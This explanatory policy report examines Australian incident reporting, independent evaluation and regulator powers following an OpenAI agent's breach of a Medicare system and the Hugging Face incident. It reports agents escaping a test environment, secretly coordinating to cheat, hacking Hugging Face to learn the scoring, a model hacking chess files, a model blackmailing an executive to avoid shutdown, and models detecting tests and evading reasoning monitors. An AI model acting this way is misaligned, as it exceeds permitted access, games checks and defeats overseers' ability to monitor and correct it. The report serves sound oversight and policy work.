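A reporting deadline could run from when the event happens, when a company first suspects it, when staff confirm it, or when the company ought to have known about it. Starting at the event would be unfair, because a company could miss the deadline before anyone had a chance to notice the event. Starting at confirmation would encourage a company to keep investigating before it reports, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

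In the Medicare case, by Information Age's timeline, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, and it took about nine more days for the Prime Minister's office to hear. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of the internal record would have made OpenAI report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The gain could have been larger, because staff may have recorded the breach before 12 August. A 24-hour limit would have gained only two more days. Neither limit would have shortened the delay before OpenAI recorded the breach, because both would run from that record.

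The next table combines the 72-hour limit with two other changes. A government contact point would pass on the news the same day, and the company would have to search the records of each run within a week.

| Rules in force | Government gets the notice | Prime Minister's office learns |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in 2026 | Day 83 | Day 92 |
| 72-hour limit | Day 57 | Day 66 |
| 72-hour limit and same-day contact point | Day 57 | Day 57 |
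| 72-hour limit, same-day contact point and weekly search | Day 10 | Day 10 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the search would have caught the breach. Even so, the debate over a 24-hour or 72-hour limit concerns the smallest part of the delay, and the time a company takes to notice a breach matters far more.

A 72-hour limit is sensible because Australian businesses already work with it under two of the laws above, and it is long enough to check that an incident happened. It would work best with a short first notice that a company can correct later. The notice might list the affected system, the time, what the agent did, whether the agent still has access, and a contact for questions. A full account could follow in 30 days. OpenAI now favours sending partial information early, and the law could make that normal practice.

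### A duty to look

If the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. This is probably the most serious objection to mandatory reporting. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report, and more bad press, than a rival that never looks. OpenAI chose to review its old runs, and a badly designed law could discourage other companies from doing the same.

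Parliament could deal with this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and search their logs on a schedule. It could also start the reporting period when a company "ought reasonably to have known" about an incident, so a company that skipped its searches could not use ignorance as a defence. The regulator could then be more lenient with companies that find and report incidents themselves.

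At the rate OpenAI was spending in October, its review would cost about US$180 million over a full year, which a smaller laboratory could not afford. But OpenAI was working through a huge backlog, and checking runs as they happen should cost less per run. Companies could also start by checking what agents with live internet access sent to other people's servers. Those records are a small part of the total, and they would show a break-in like June's.

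Automated searches also make mistakes, which affects when the 72-hour clock should start. If a billion runs contained 100 real incidents, and the search software caught them all but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100,000, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in a hundred would be genuine. If every flag started the clock, most of the reports sent to the government would be false alarms. It would be better to give the company a few days to have a person check each flag, and to start the 72 hours once that person has reasonable grounds to think the incident is real.

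The logs are also useful after an incident has been reported. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes depend too heavily on public information, which leaves out sensitive but useful records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. It recommends that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. In the Medicare case, such records, unlike an email summarising the agent's actions, might show whether the agent had recognised that the data was off limits, which would help explain why it carried on.

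### Who should receive the report?

An OpenAI spokesperson said in September, "We notified the organizations," as quoted by Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Albanese complained partly that the company had used a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. The bill should require notice of a break-in to both the system's owner, who has to fix the flaw, and the government, which has to work out whether the same agent has been in other systems.

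A legal deadline would not help much if the report went to an unmonitored inbox. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, according to Information Age, but OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in the middle of a working week. In the worked example, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on Saturday 15 August, and an email sent that day might have waited just as long.

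ASD is the obvious agency to receive reports first, because it already takes reports under the critical infrastructure law and runs a 24-hour cyber security hotline. But sending OpenAI's report directly to ASD would have saved only part of the nine days. Services Australia told ASD's cyber security centre on 15 September, as EconoTimes reported, and the news still took about four days to reach the Prime Minister's office. So the contact point also needs a list of people to call and a rule for when to call them.

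A standard form could help with this. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. A question such as "Did an AI system do this without a person telling it to?" would have made it hard to miss that the AI system had acted without instruction. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which are a starting point for the form, though nobody should have to complete all of them in the first 72 hours.

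The AI safety regulator will also need the reports. It would make sense for companies to file once with ASD, which would pass the report to the regulator and the institute, so that a company doesn't have to work out which agency needs which form during an emergency.

### What should become public?

A company's report may describe a flaw that the affected system's owner has not yet fixed. Attackers could use a leaked report as instructions, and a central collection of such reports would be a tempting target. This is a good reason not to publish reports immediately, but a weaker objection to confidential reporting, because the first notice can leave out sensitive details. For example, the company could state in its first notice that an agent got into a server through the server's reporting tool, and give the commands the agent used only to the server's owner.

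Some developers may also hesitate to tell ASD about flaws, because its intelligence staff could exploit those that aren't publicly known. ASD's published principles favour disclosing the flaws it finds, with exceptions for national security. Parliament could remove most of the worry by barring ASD from using incident reports to break into other systems.

Secrecy matters much less once the owner has fixed the flaw. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* suggests a useful standard, which is to publish enough to show "what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked". Disclosure in the Medicare case met that standard only five months after the breach, when details of who noticed and who acted came out. The law could require a public summary within, say, 90 days of the first notice, which is how long security researchers commonly allow for a fix before they publish a flaw.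 The regulator could extend the period when a repair takes longer.

Publishing near misses is harder. A company will describe an embarrassing failure more frankly if it expects officials, rather than newspapers, to read the report. Publishing totals by company and type of event would be a reasonable compromise, but the totals should be interpreted carefully because the company with the most reports may be the one that searches hardest for near misses.

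### Should reporters get legal protection?

Recommendation 4 is modelled on the "limited use" rules in laws such as the Cyber Security Act 2024. Under that Act, an organisation affected by a cyber incident can voluntarily give information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and officials generally cannot use it to take civil or regulatory action against that organisation. Officials can still use the information to investigate crimes, and the organisation can still be held liable if a regulator obtains the same facts through its own powers.

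These rules would need changes to suit AI developers. They protect organisations that suffer an incident, whereas OpenAI's agent caused one. They also apply mainly to voluntary reports, though the Act gives similar protection to compulsory reports on ransom payments, so a report can be both compulsory and protected.

If reports are protected, a company might report everything to make the information harder for the regulator to use. Parliament could reduce that risk by protecting only what a company reports on time and in good faith, and by leaving the regulator free to investigate the underlying conduct. A company that concealed a breach for a month would then lose the protection and also face any penalty for late reporting.

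Reports of near misses deserve stronger protection, since the government is unlikely to learn of these events any other way. American aviation has used such a system since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Australia could similarly have companies report near misses to the Australian AI Safety Institute, which cannot penalise anyone, while the regulator deals with actual break-ins.

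The wording of recommendation 4 in PM&C's review would allow protections for employees too, and they may need them most. Employees could know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. A reporting duty on companies does little to help the government in that case unless an employee speaks up, and an engineer who might lose their job or be sued for breaching a confidentiality agreement has good reason to stay silent.

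## Who would evaluate frontier models, and what could they learn?

Albanese's plan would make frontier AI companies "allow independent evaluations of their models", according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). White calls this third-party evaluation, which suggests that a company could not use its own staff. The government has not named an evaluator, chosen any tests or explained what would happen after a bad result. A company might have to delay releasing a model that did badly, or it might not have to act on the results.

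The details matter because an afternoon with a public chatbot and a month with a company's internal records could both count as independent evaluation.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is an experiment to find out what a model can do, or how it tends to behave. Suppose an evaluator wanted to know whether a research agent would break into a website that did not publish the figures it needed. The evaluator could:

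1. define the behaviour precisely, for example as using a security flaw to open unpublished files without an instruction to do so;
2. build 50 imitation statistics websites, each with a flaw, and leave the figures off half of them;
3. give the agent an ordinary research question for each site and run it 20 times, because the same model can act differently on each attempt;
4. score all 1,000 runs by checking the commands the agent sent as well as its answers;
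5. judge what the scores suggest about the agent's behaviour on real websites.

Leaving out the figures in step 2 matters because agents often misbehave when they are stuck. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. An evaluator who set only solvable tasks might have seen little misbehaviour.

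Scoring is hard because a model can cheat to get the right result. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney, Charlton described a model that was losing to a chess program and hacked the files storing the positions of the pieces. A scorer that checked only the result would have recorded a win. Checking how a model got its result takes much longer, so evaluators often use another AI model to do it, which also makes mistakes.

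The last step is to interpret the scores, and a dramatic score is easy to misread. Charlton also described a test in which a model managing a fictional company's email received information that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model responded with blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton pointed out that researchers had engineered the situation and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a simulation. The result shows that the model was capable of blackmail, but it is very weak evidence of how often an AI assistant would resort to it in ordinary office work. Estimating that would take a large sample of such work.

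A perfect score has limits too. If an agent breaks into a site with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no break-ins in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that the agent breaks in on fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. Showing that the rate was below one in ten million would take about 30 million clean runs. Evaluators can't rule out very rare failures by counting clean runs, so they look for the conditions that provoke a failure and study those closely.

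### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Charlton cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of "situational awareness" in frontier models, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances, including whether someone is testing them.

OpenAI's latest models make the problem more pressing. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's account of the model's tests and risks, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

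The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but it can also behave worse. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had thought a great deal about how the test would score them. Most already had the correct answer through cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

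Evaluators have several partial remedies. They can make a test look more like real work, with messy files and no obvious trap, and compare the results with records of how people actually use the model. They can also read the model's written reasoning and separate the runs in which it mentions a test. If an agent mentioned a test in 600 of 1,000 runs and broke into no sites in those, but broke into a site in four of the other 400, its overall break-in rate would be 0.4 per cent. The more useful figure would be the 1 per cent rate in the runs where it gave no sign of recognising the test.

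A more experimental method is to find and suppress the activity inside a model associated with recognising a test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The method is promising but requires access to the model's internal workings, which most outsiders lack. Reading the model's written reasoning requires less access, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

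### Testing, auditing and investigating

Besides testing a model, an outsider can check a company's safety by auditing its safeguards or investigating incidents. An auditor examines which training runs staff monitor, what agents can reach on the internet, and who can stop a run. After something has gone wrong, an investigator tries to establish what happened and why.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, wants investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log cases in which agents clearly violate people's intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. An investigation can explain real behaviour in a way that an artificial test cannot, but it may come after the harm has occurred.

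Evaluations should examine how developers monitor their models as well as test the models themselves. The announced duty refers to evaluations of models, which could be read narrowly as covering testing alone. OpenAI used monitors that read agents' reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. An auditor could have discovered that gap by asking for a list of unmonitored runs. OpenAI later estimated that monitoring those evaluations would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because it assumes the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident.

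### How much access would evaluators need?

What an evaluator can learn depends heavily on what the company provides. The levels of access in the table usually build on one another.

| Access | What an evaluator could do | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Set any task that a customer could set | Unreleased models, and how the model behaves without the product's safeguards |
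| Model awaiting release, with safeguards off | Measure its full abilities before the public gets it | What happened during training |
| Internal models and their written reasoning | Test prototypes and see why an agent took a step | Failures in earlier runs |
| Logs of earlier runs | Look for real incidents and near misses | Who noticed them and what they did |
| Staff and internal documents | Ask about warnings and decisions | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to say |

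A public product can behave very differently from a model used inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure while attempting the same kind of task. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. If a model did this in one run in 50 without those protections, an evaluator using the public set-up might see it less than once in 5,000 runs. The evaluator could accurately report that the product was quite safe while knowing almost nothing about the risk inside the company.

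Companies have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. A model without safeguards is dangerous if someone steals an evaluator's password, and logs can reveal how a company trains its models. Evaluators can reduce both risks by working at the company's offices on its equipment.

Some developers already allow this kind of access voluntarily. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR was studying whether agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. It wrote a private report for each participant, and the companies had a say over the non-public evidence. METR learned things it could not have learned from public products, but any company that disliked the terms could have declined to take part.

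### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best recent example of deep outside access came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, while Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about US$400,000 in computing credits that it gave them.

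The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand. These covered which models took part and what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test's design had contributed.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and had spoken to nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and put it off limits even to its own researchers.

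The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After two draft reports from the investigators raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided much more data. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but the case also shows that a short visit can miss a lot.

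With this material, Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct much of what happened. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, cooperated to cheat on a test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to identify that motive, because the commands alone would look much like an attempt to steal the answers.

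By agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the main model, so they could not change its instructions and see whether it still attacked, which would have been a good test of their explanations.

There was also too much data for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often favoured the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the analysis agents had lied to them but could not rule it out. Future evaluators could have a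 model from another developer analyse a sample of the same records, then look closely at any disagreements.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators kept the right to state whether it had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, apart from the redactions they described. They also wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their choices during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

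That admission is a strong argument for a legal duty to give evaluators access. An evaluator who needs a company's invitation has a reason to soften criticism. Under that duty, a company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next evaluation, though it could still hire a gentler evaluator if the law let it choose.

### The dispute over three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

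OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

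Wang gave a different explanation, saying OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that its technical staff had not acted on her request to remove the access.

OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the evidence does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an evaluator. But the dismissals could make other staff more cautious, whatever the reason. In their letter, the three also worried that OpenAI might use their departure to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access.

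The bill could reduce this uncertainty by listing what employees may give an authorised evaluator and protecting those who provide it. Clear rules would also help a company act against someone who shared material in breach of the rules.

### Who could do the work?

**The Australian AI Safety Institute** is the obvious candidate to evaluate frontier models. Charlton called it "a national testing capability". It was testing frontier models with technical partners, but he did not name the models or give any results. Kate Conroy runs the institute. The government appointed her in May, according to Shepparton News. Her team includes people who have worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.

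The Australian Government says the institute also collaborates with frontier AI laboratories on safety and security under memorandums of understanding. These are usually not legally binding, so the new duty could give the institute a firmer right of access.

Money may be a tighter constraint. METR's six days of analysis used credits worth roughly A$600,000, or about 2 per cent of the institute's initial government funding of A$29.9 million. That covered one incident and excluded salaries. If the institute had to evaluate every new frontier model, it would need a larger budget or a rule requiring companies to supply the computing.

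Companies may speak more openly to the institute because it cannot fine them. They would have less reason to be open if the institute passed everything it learned to the new AI safety regulator, but the regulator could not act on results it never saw. A reasonable compromise would be for the institute to pass on the findings of every evaluation and keep informal discussions with engineers confidential.

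**Foreign institutes** have more experience. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026 that give it access to their testing methods and expertise. It also takes part in joint tests through an international network of institutes, though these tests are mainly meant to improve measurement.

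If Australia accepted foreign test results, companies would not have to repeat the tests, and scarce specialists could work on something new. But another country's institute answers to its own government and may not be free to share what it finds. It might also have little interest in questions that matter to Australia, such as how AI agents interact with old government websites.

**Private evaluators** such as METR and Redwood can bring specialists together quickly, and their staff have already worked inside the leading laboratories. But they depend on the companies they evaluate. Although METR takes no payment for this work, it needs access and computing credits, and a commercial firm would also need clients. The regulator could approve a list of evaluators, assign one to each company, and fund the work through a levy on all the companies.

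Intelligence agencies could also evaluate models, since the parliamentary committee wanted them to see some new ones early. They would be good at testing a model's hacking ability but would probably keep most of the results secret.

A mixed system seems best. The institute could set the tests and check the work, private evaluators could do much of the testing, and both could borrow British methods.

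### Would testing before release have caught the June breach?

A rule that required testing only before release probably would not have covered the Medicare agent, because it was still in training. Nor would it ever have required anyone to test the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Evaluators could instead test saved copies of a model at intervals during training. OpenAI's review suggests this might reveal a trend. In one training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. The Medicare agent may have developed differently, but repeated tests would at least have given staff a chance to notice similar changes.

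The logs also contained warnings. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp how significant this was. An outside evaluator with the same records might have recognised the danger or missed it too. Regular outside checks would make such signs more likely to be recognised.

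More testing also brings risk. The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, when agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had tested and believed was secure. A law that encouraged many more such evaluations without requiring strict containment could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. Government testers should also use strict containment, since they would be running dangerous models on computers that OpenAI's engineers do not control.

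For breaches during training, auditing the safeguards is likely to be more useful than testing finished models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could pick 50 such alerts at random and check how long staff took to pause the activity or dismiss the alarm.

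## What powers would the new regulator need?

An auditor may discover that staff at an AI company ignored an alarm, but can't make the company change anything. The regulator would have to do that, and the government has said very little about how.

### What the government has said

The regulator could seek penalties against companies that breach the safety and security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age. McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that the penalties would be financial. The government has not announced the size of the penalties or the regulator's head, budget or start date.

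The government also has not announced whether it will set up a new statutory body (one that Parliament creates, with powers of its own) or give the work to an existing agency. A new body could hire specialists and concentrate on AI, but it might take a year or more to become useful. An existing agency already has lawyers and investigators, but it also has other priorities. One compromise would be to follow the model of the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety. The Commissioner holds an independent office with its own legal powers, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority supplies the staff.

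The division of work between the regulator and the other AI bodies is only partly clear. Information Age reported that, according to officials, the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments. The regulator would presumably decide what to do about a bad result, but nobody has said whether the institute would have to hand its results over. The Office of AI is coordinating the design of the standards and could keep writing the detailed rules once the Act is in force. It should probably stay out of enforcement, because it sits in the Prime Minister's department, which also wants AI companies to build data centres in Australia. Decisions to take those companies to court should be made more independently of that goal.

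The regulator's work would also overlap with eSafety's. In November, Parliament passed the digital duty of care for online services (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The bill's minimum standards extend to AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026). eSafety would therefore handle a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, while the AI safety regulator would handle an agent that broke into a server. If a company released a model with poor safeguards and people used it to make abuse images, both might investigate, so the AI bill should specify which of them leads.

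### The usual tools

Since civil penalties come from a court, "enforce significant penalties" must mean that the regulator sues and asks a judge for one. Many federal regulators take their enforcement powers from a template, the Regulatory Powers Act 2014, which Parliament can apply to a new scheme in a few clauses. With some additions, the normal set of tools is:

- a demand for information, which requires a company to answer questions or produce documents by a set date;
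- entry and inspection, with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant;
- an infringement notice, which lets a company pay a fixed sum to avoid going to court;
- an enforceable undertaking, a written promise to the regulator that a court can order the company to keep;
- an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it;
- a civil penalty.

The template has no general power to demand information, so the AI bill would have to add one. The bill could also include remedial directions, which are orders to fix a problem. Lander & Rogers list these among eSafety's powers under the duty of care bill. The regulator can issue them itself without waiting for a court.

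The government has not matched tools to duties. The table shows a plausible match.

| Announced duty | Tool it would need most | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Inspection, then a remedial direction | Ordering a company to close a gap in its test environment |
| Managing serious risks | Demand for information; injunction in urgent cases | Getting the raw test results behind a decision to release a model |
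| Independent evaluations | Direction to give access | Making a company open a prototype or its logs to evaluators |
| Rapid incident reporting | Civil penalty | Punishing a report that arrives weeks late |
| Published frameworks | Infringement notice | Dealing with a missing or out-of-date document |
| Compliance with updated standards | Enforceable undertaking | Agreeing a timetable with a company that needs new systems |

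Inspection is the weakest of these powers against a foreign company, because an Australian warrant has no force overseas. The parliamentary committee on AI suggested one way around this in an October letter that recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. A company would have to agree to that, so Parliament would need to make it a condition of doing business in Australia.

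The standard tools are too slow for an emergency. If an AI agent is attacking hospitals, the regulator needs the company to shut it down within minutes, and even an urgent injunction takes hours or days. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" as a gap. Australia could let the regulator issue an emergency direction that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it. The time limit would matter because stopping a large training run by mistake could cost a company millions of dollars.

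### eSafety and X Corp

The government set up eSafety in 2015, and its main targets are large American technology firms, so its record is the best local guide to what would happen with a new AI regulator. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, it can demand information, order companies to remove material, issue infringement notices, accept undertakings, and seek injunctions and penalties in the Federal Court. Its two best-known court disputes were with X Corp, the owner of X (formerly Twitter).

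The first began in February 2023, when eSafety gave Twitter a legal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Three weeks later Twitter merged into X Corp, which then left some answers blank or incomplete. In October 2023 eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, which matches 37 days at the standard company rate at the time of A$16,500 a day. X Corp did not pay. It argued that it had no duty to answer because the company that received the notice no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did three appeal judges in July 2025.

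eSafety won, but it took 29 months to establish that X Corp had to answer its questions, and the rulings did not set the amount of any court penalty. A frontier AI company might release several generations of models in that time. Parliament could prevent a repeat of this argument by stating in the law that duties pass to any successor company. AI firms merge and restructure often enough to make that worthwhile.

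The case also concerned only whether X Corp had answered eSafety's questions. Those questions were about the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) describes as non-binding, and eSafety could not penalise X Corp for failing to meet the expectations. The new duty of care replaces them. An AI regulator that could demand a safety framework but not penalise a company for ignoring it would be in the same position as eSafety was in 2023.

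eSafety lost the other case. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney, and eSafety ordered X Corp to remove 65 posts containing the video. X Corp hid them from users in Australia, but anyone here with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, could still watch. eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X Corp hide the posts worldwide. It got a temporary order six days after its notice, and in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. The Act required "all reasonable steps", and he held that this did not include controlling what people in every other country could see. eSafety dropped the case in June and got no penalty.

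That ruling matters a great deal for AI. X Corp could at least hide a post in one country and leave it up in others, but an order to pause a training run in Texas would necessarily apply to conduct outside Australia. The bill should expressly allow the regulator to make such orders. A court might also be more comfortable with them than it was with the order about the video, since making a company contain its own agent does not decide what foreigners may read.

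Parliament has since strengthened eSafety's powers. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reported that a Senate committee supported giving eSafety more authority and raising civil penalties for the large platforms in August. Andrew Bushnell of the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that the wider powers allowed "regulatory fishing expeditions". That worry is reasonable for a regulator of online speech, but it is less persuasive for AI agents, because the June breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's own records and only someone searching without a specific suspicion was likely to find it.

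### Collecting from a company overseas

American courts generally will not enforce another country's fines, so the regulator could collect a penalty against OpenAI only from the company's assets in Australia, such as bank accounts, equipment or money that local customers owe. A large data centre would make collection much easier, which is another reason for the government to want them here.

For a company with few local assets, the bill could:

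- require a representative in Australia who can receive legal documents, so that no case stalls over whether the company got them;
- make any local subsidiary liable for its parent's penalties;
- require a bond or bank guarantee before the company sells its most advanced models here.

The bond is the most useful of these powers and also the most likely to annoy companies. It would be unnecessary for most of them, because companies usually argue their case in a country where they want to keep their customers. X Corp hired lawyers and argued its case even though it had cut back heavily in Australia by the time eSafety took action against it.

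### Blocking access to the market

A regulator's last resort is to bar a company from the market. Under the Online Safety Act, eSafety can already ask the Federal Court to order a social media company to stop providing a service in Australia if the company has breached certain rules at least twice in a year and the service has become a significant risk to community safety as a result. eSafety did not seek such an order in either X Corp case.

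Blocking would work worse for AI. It would hurt every hospital, bank and student that relies on the model, and some of them would get around it with a VPN. It also would not prevent a breach like the one in June, since an agent in an American data centre can visit an Australian website whether or not Australians can buy ChatGPT. AI firms could also threaten to leave. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, pointed out that a smaller market like Australia is easier for them to desert, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026).

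Smaller restrictions would be a more credible threat. The regulator could delay the launch of a company's newest model while existing customers keep the old one, or the government could stop signing new contracts with the company. Either would cost the company money without switching off a service people use every day.

### How large should a penalty be?

Shen thought the digital duty of care might serve as a benchmark. Its maximum penalty for a company is A$109.2 million, or US$78.6 million at the rate MLex (2026) used. The base maximum is 60,000 penalty units, the units used to set federal fines. At A$364 each, they come to A$21.84 million, which the template Act multiplies by five for companies. The maximum for an ordinary breach of the Online Safety Act used to be 500 units, or A$910,000 for a company at today's unit value.

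An AI company's revenue gives a sense of what these sums would mean to it. Anthropic's revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI's was reportedly US$10 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, November 2026). The last row of the table uses 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, the maximum under the European Union's data protection law, with annual revenue estimated as four times the quarterly figure.

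| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach, older Online Safety Act rate | A$910,000 | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Digital duty of care | A$109.2 million | 17 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 per cent of worldwide revenue | A$2.2 billion (OpenAI) or A$3.8 billion (Anthropic) | 15 days | 15 days |

Comparing the fines with revenue understates their effect. Anthropic had an operating loss of US$567 million that quarter, and a maximum duty of care penalty would have increased the loss by about 14 per cent.

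A better test is whether breaking the rule would save the company money. Roughly, a fine deters when

size of the fine × chance of having to pay it > money saved by breaking the rule.

Suppose the law required a search like OpenAI's review of its old runs, which would cost about US$180 million a year at October's rate. A single fine of US$78.6 million, the duty of care maximum, would not deter a company from skipping the search, even if the company were certain to pay. If it had a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed US$720 million, or about A$1 billion. But if the law required only routine checks costing US$18 million a year, the duty of care maximum would be just about enough at the same odds.

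The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a September draft, refers to a section of the template Act that treats each day of lateness as a separate breach, so penalties can add up daily. The duty of care bill allows 6,000 penalty units (A$10.9 million for a company) for failures such as missing transparency reports. If the AI bill copied both rules and set a 72-hour reporting deadline, OpenAI could have faced a penalty of up to A$284 million for staying silent for 26 days past that deadline. A judge would almost certainly order far less, because courts reduce a total that is out of proportion to the conduct.

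Infringement notices, by contrast, would be too small at the standard rate. One would cost a company A$21,840 per breach today, which OpenAI earns in about 12 seconds. Parliament would have to set a much higher rate for the notices to be worth issuing.

Fines based on worldwide revenue would deter companies best, but they could also persuade a company to leave Australia. If Australia supplied 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which is somewhat more than its share of the world economy, a fine of 4 per cent of worldwide revenue would equal two years of the company's Australian revenue. The Queenslander noted that Labor had baulked at imposing similar penalties on social media companies.

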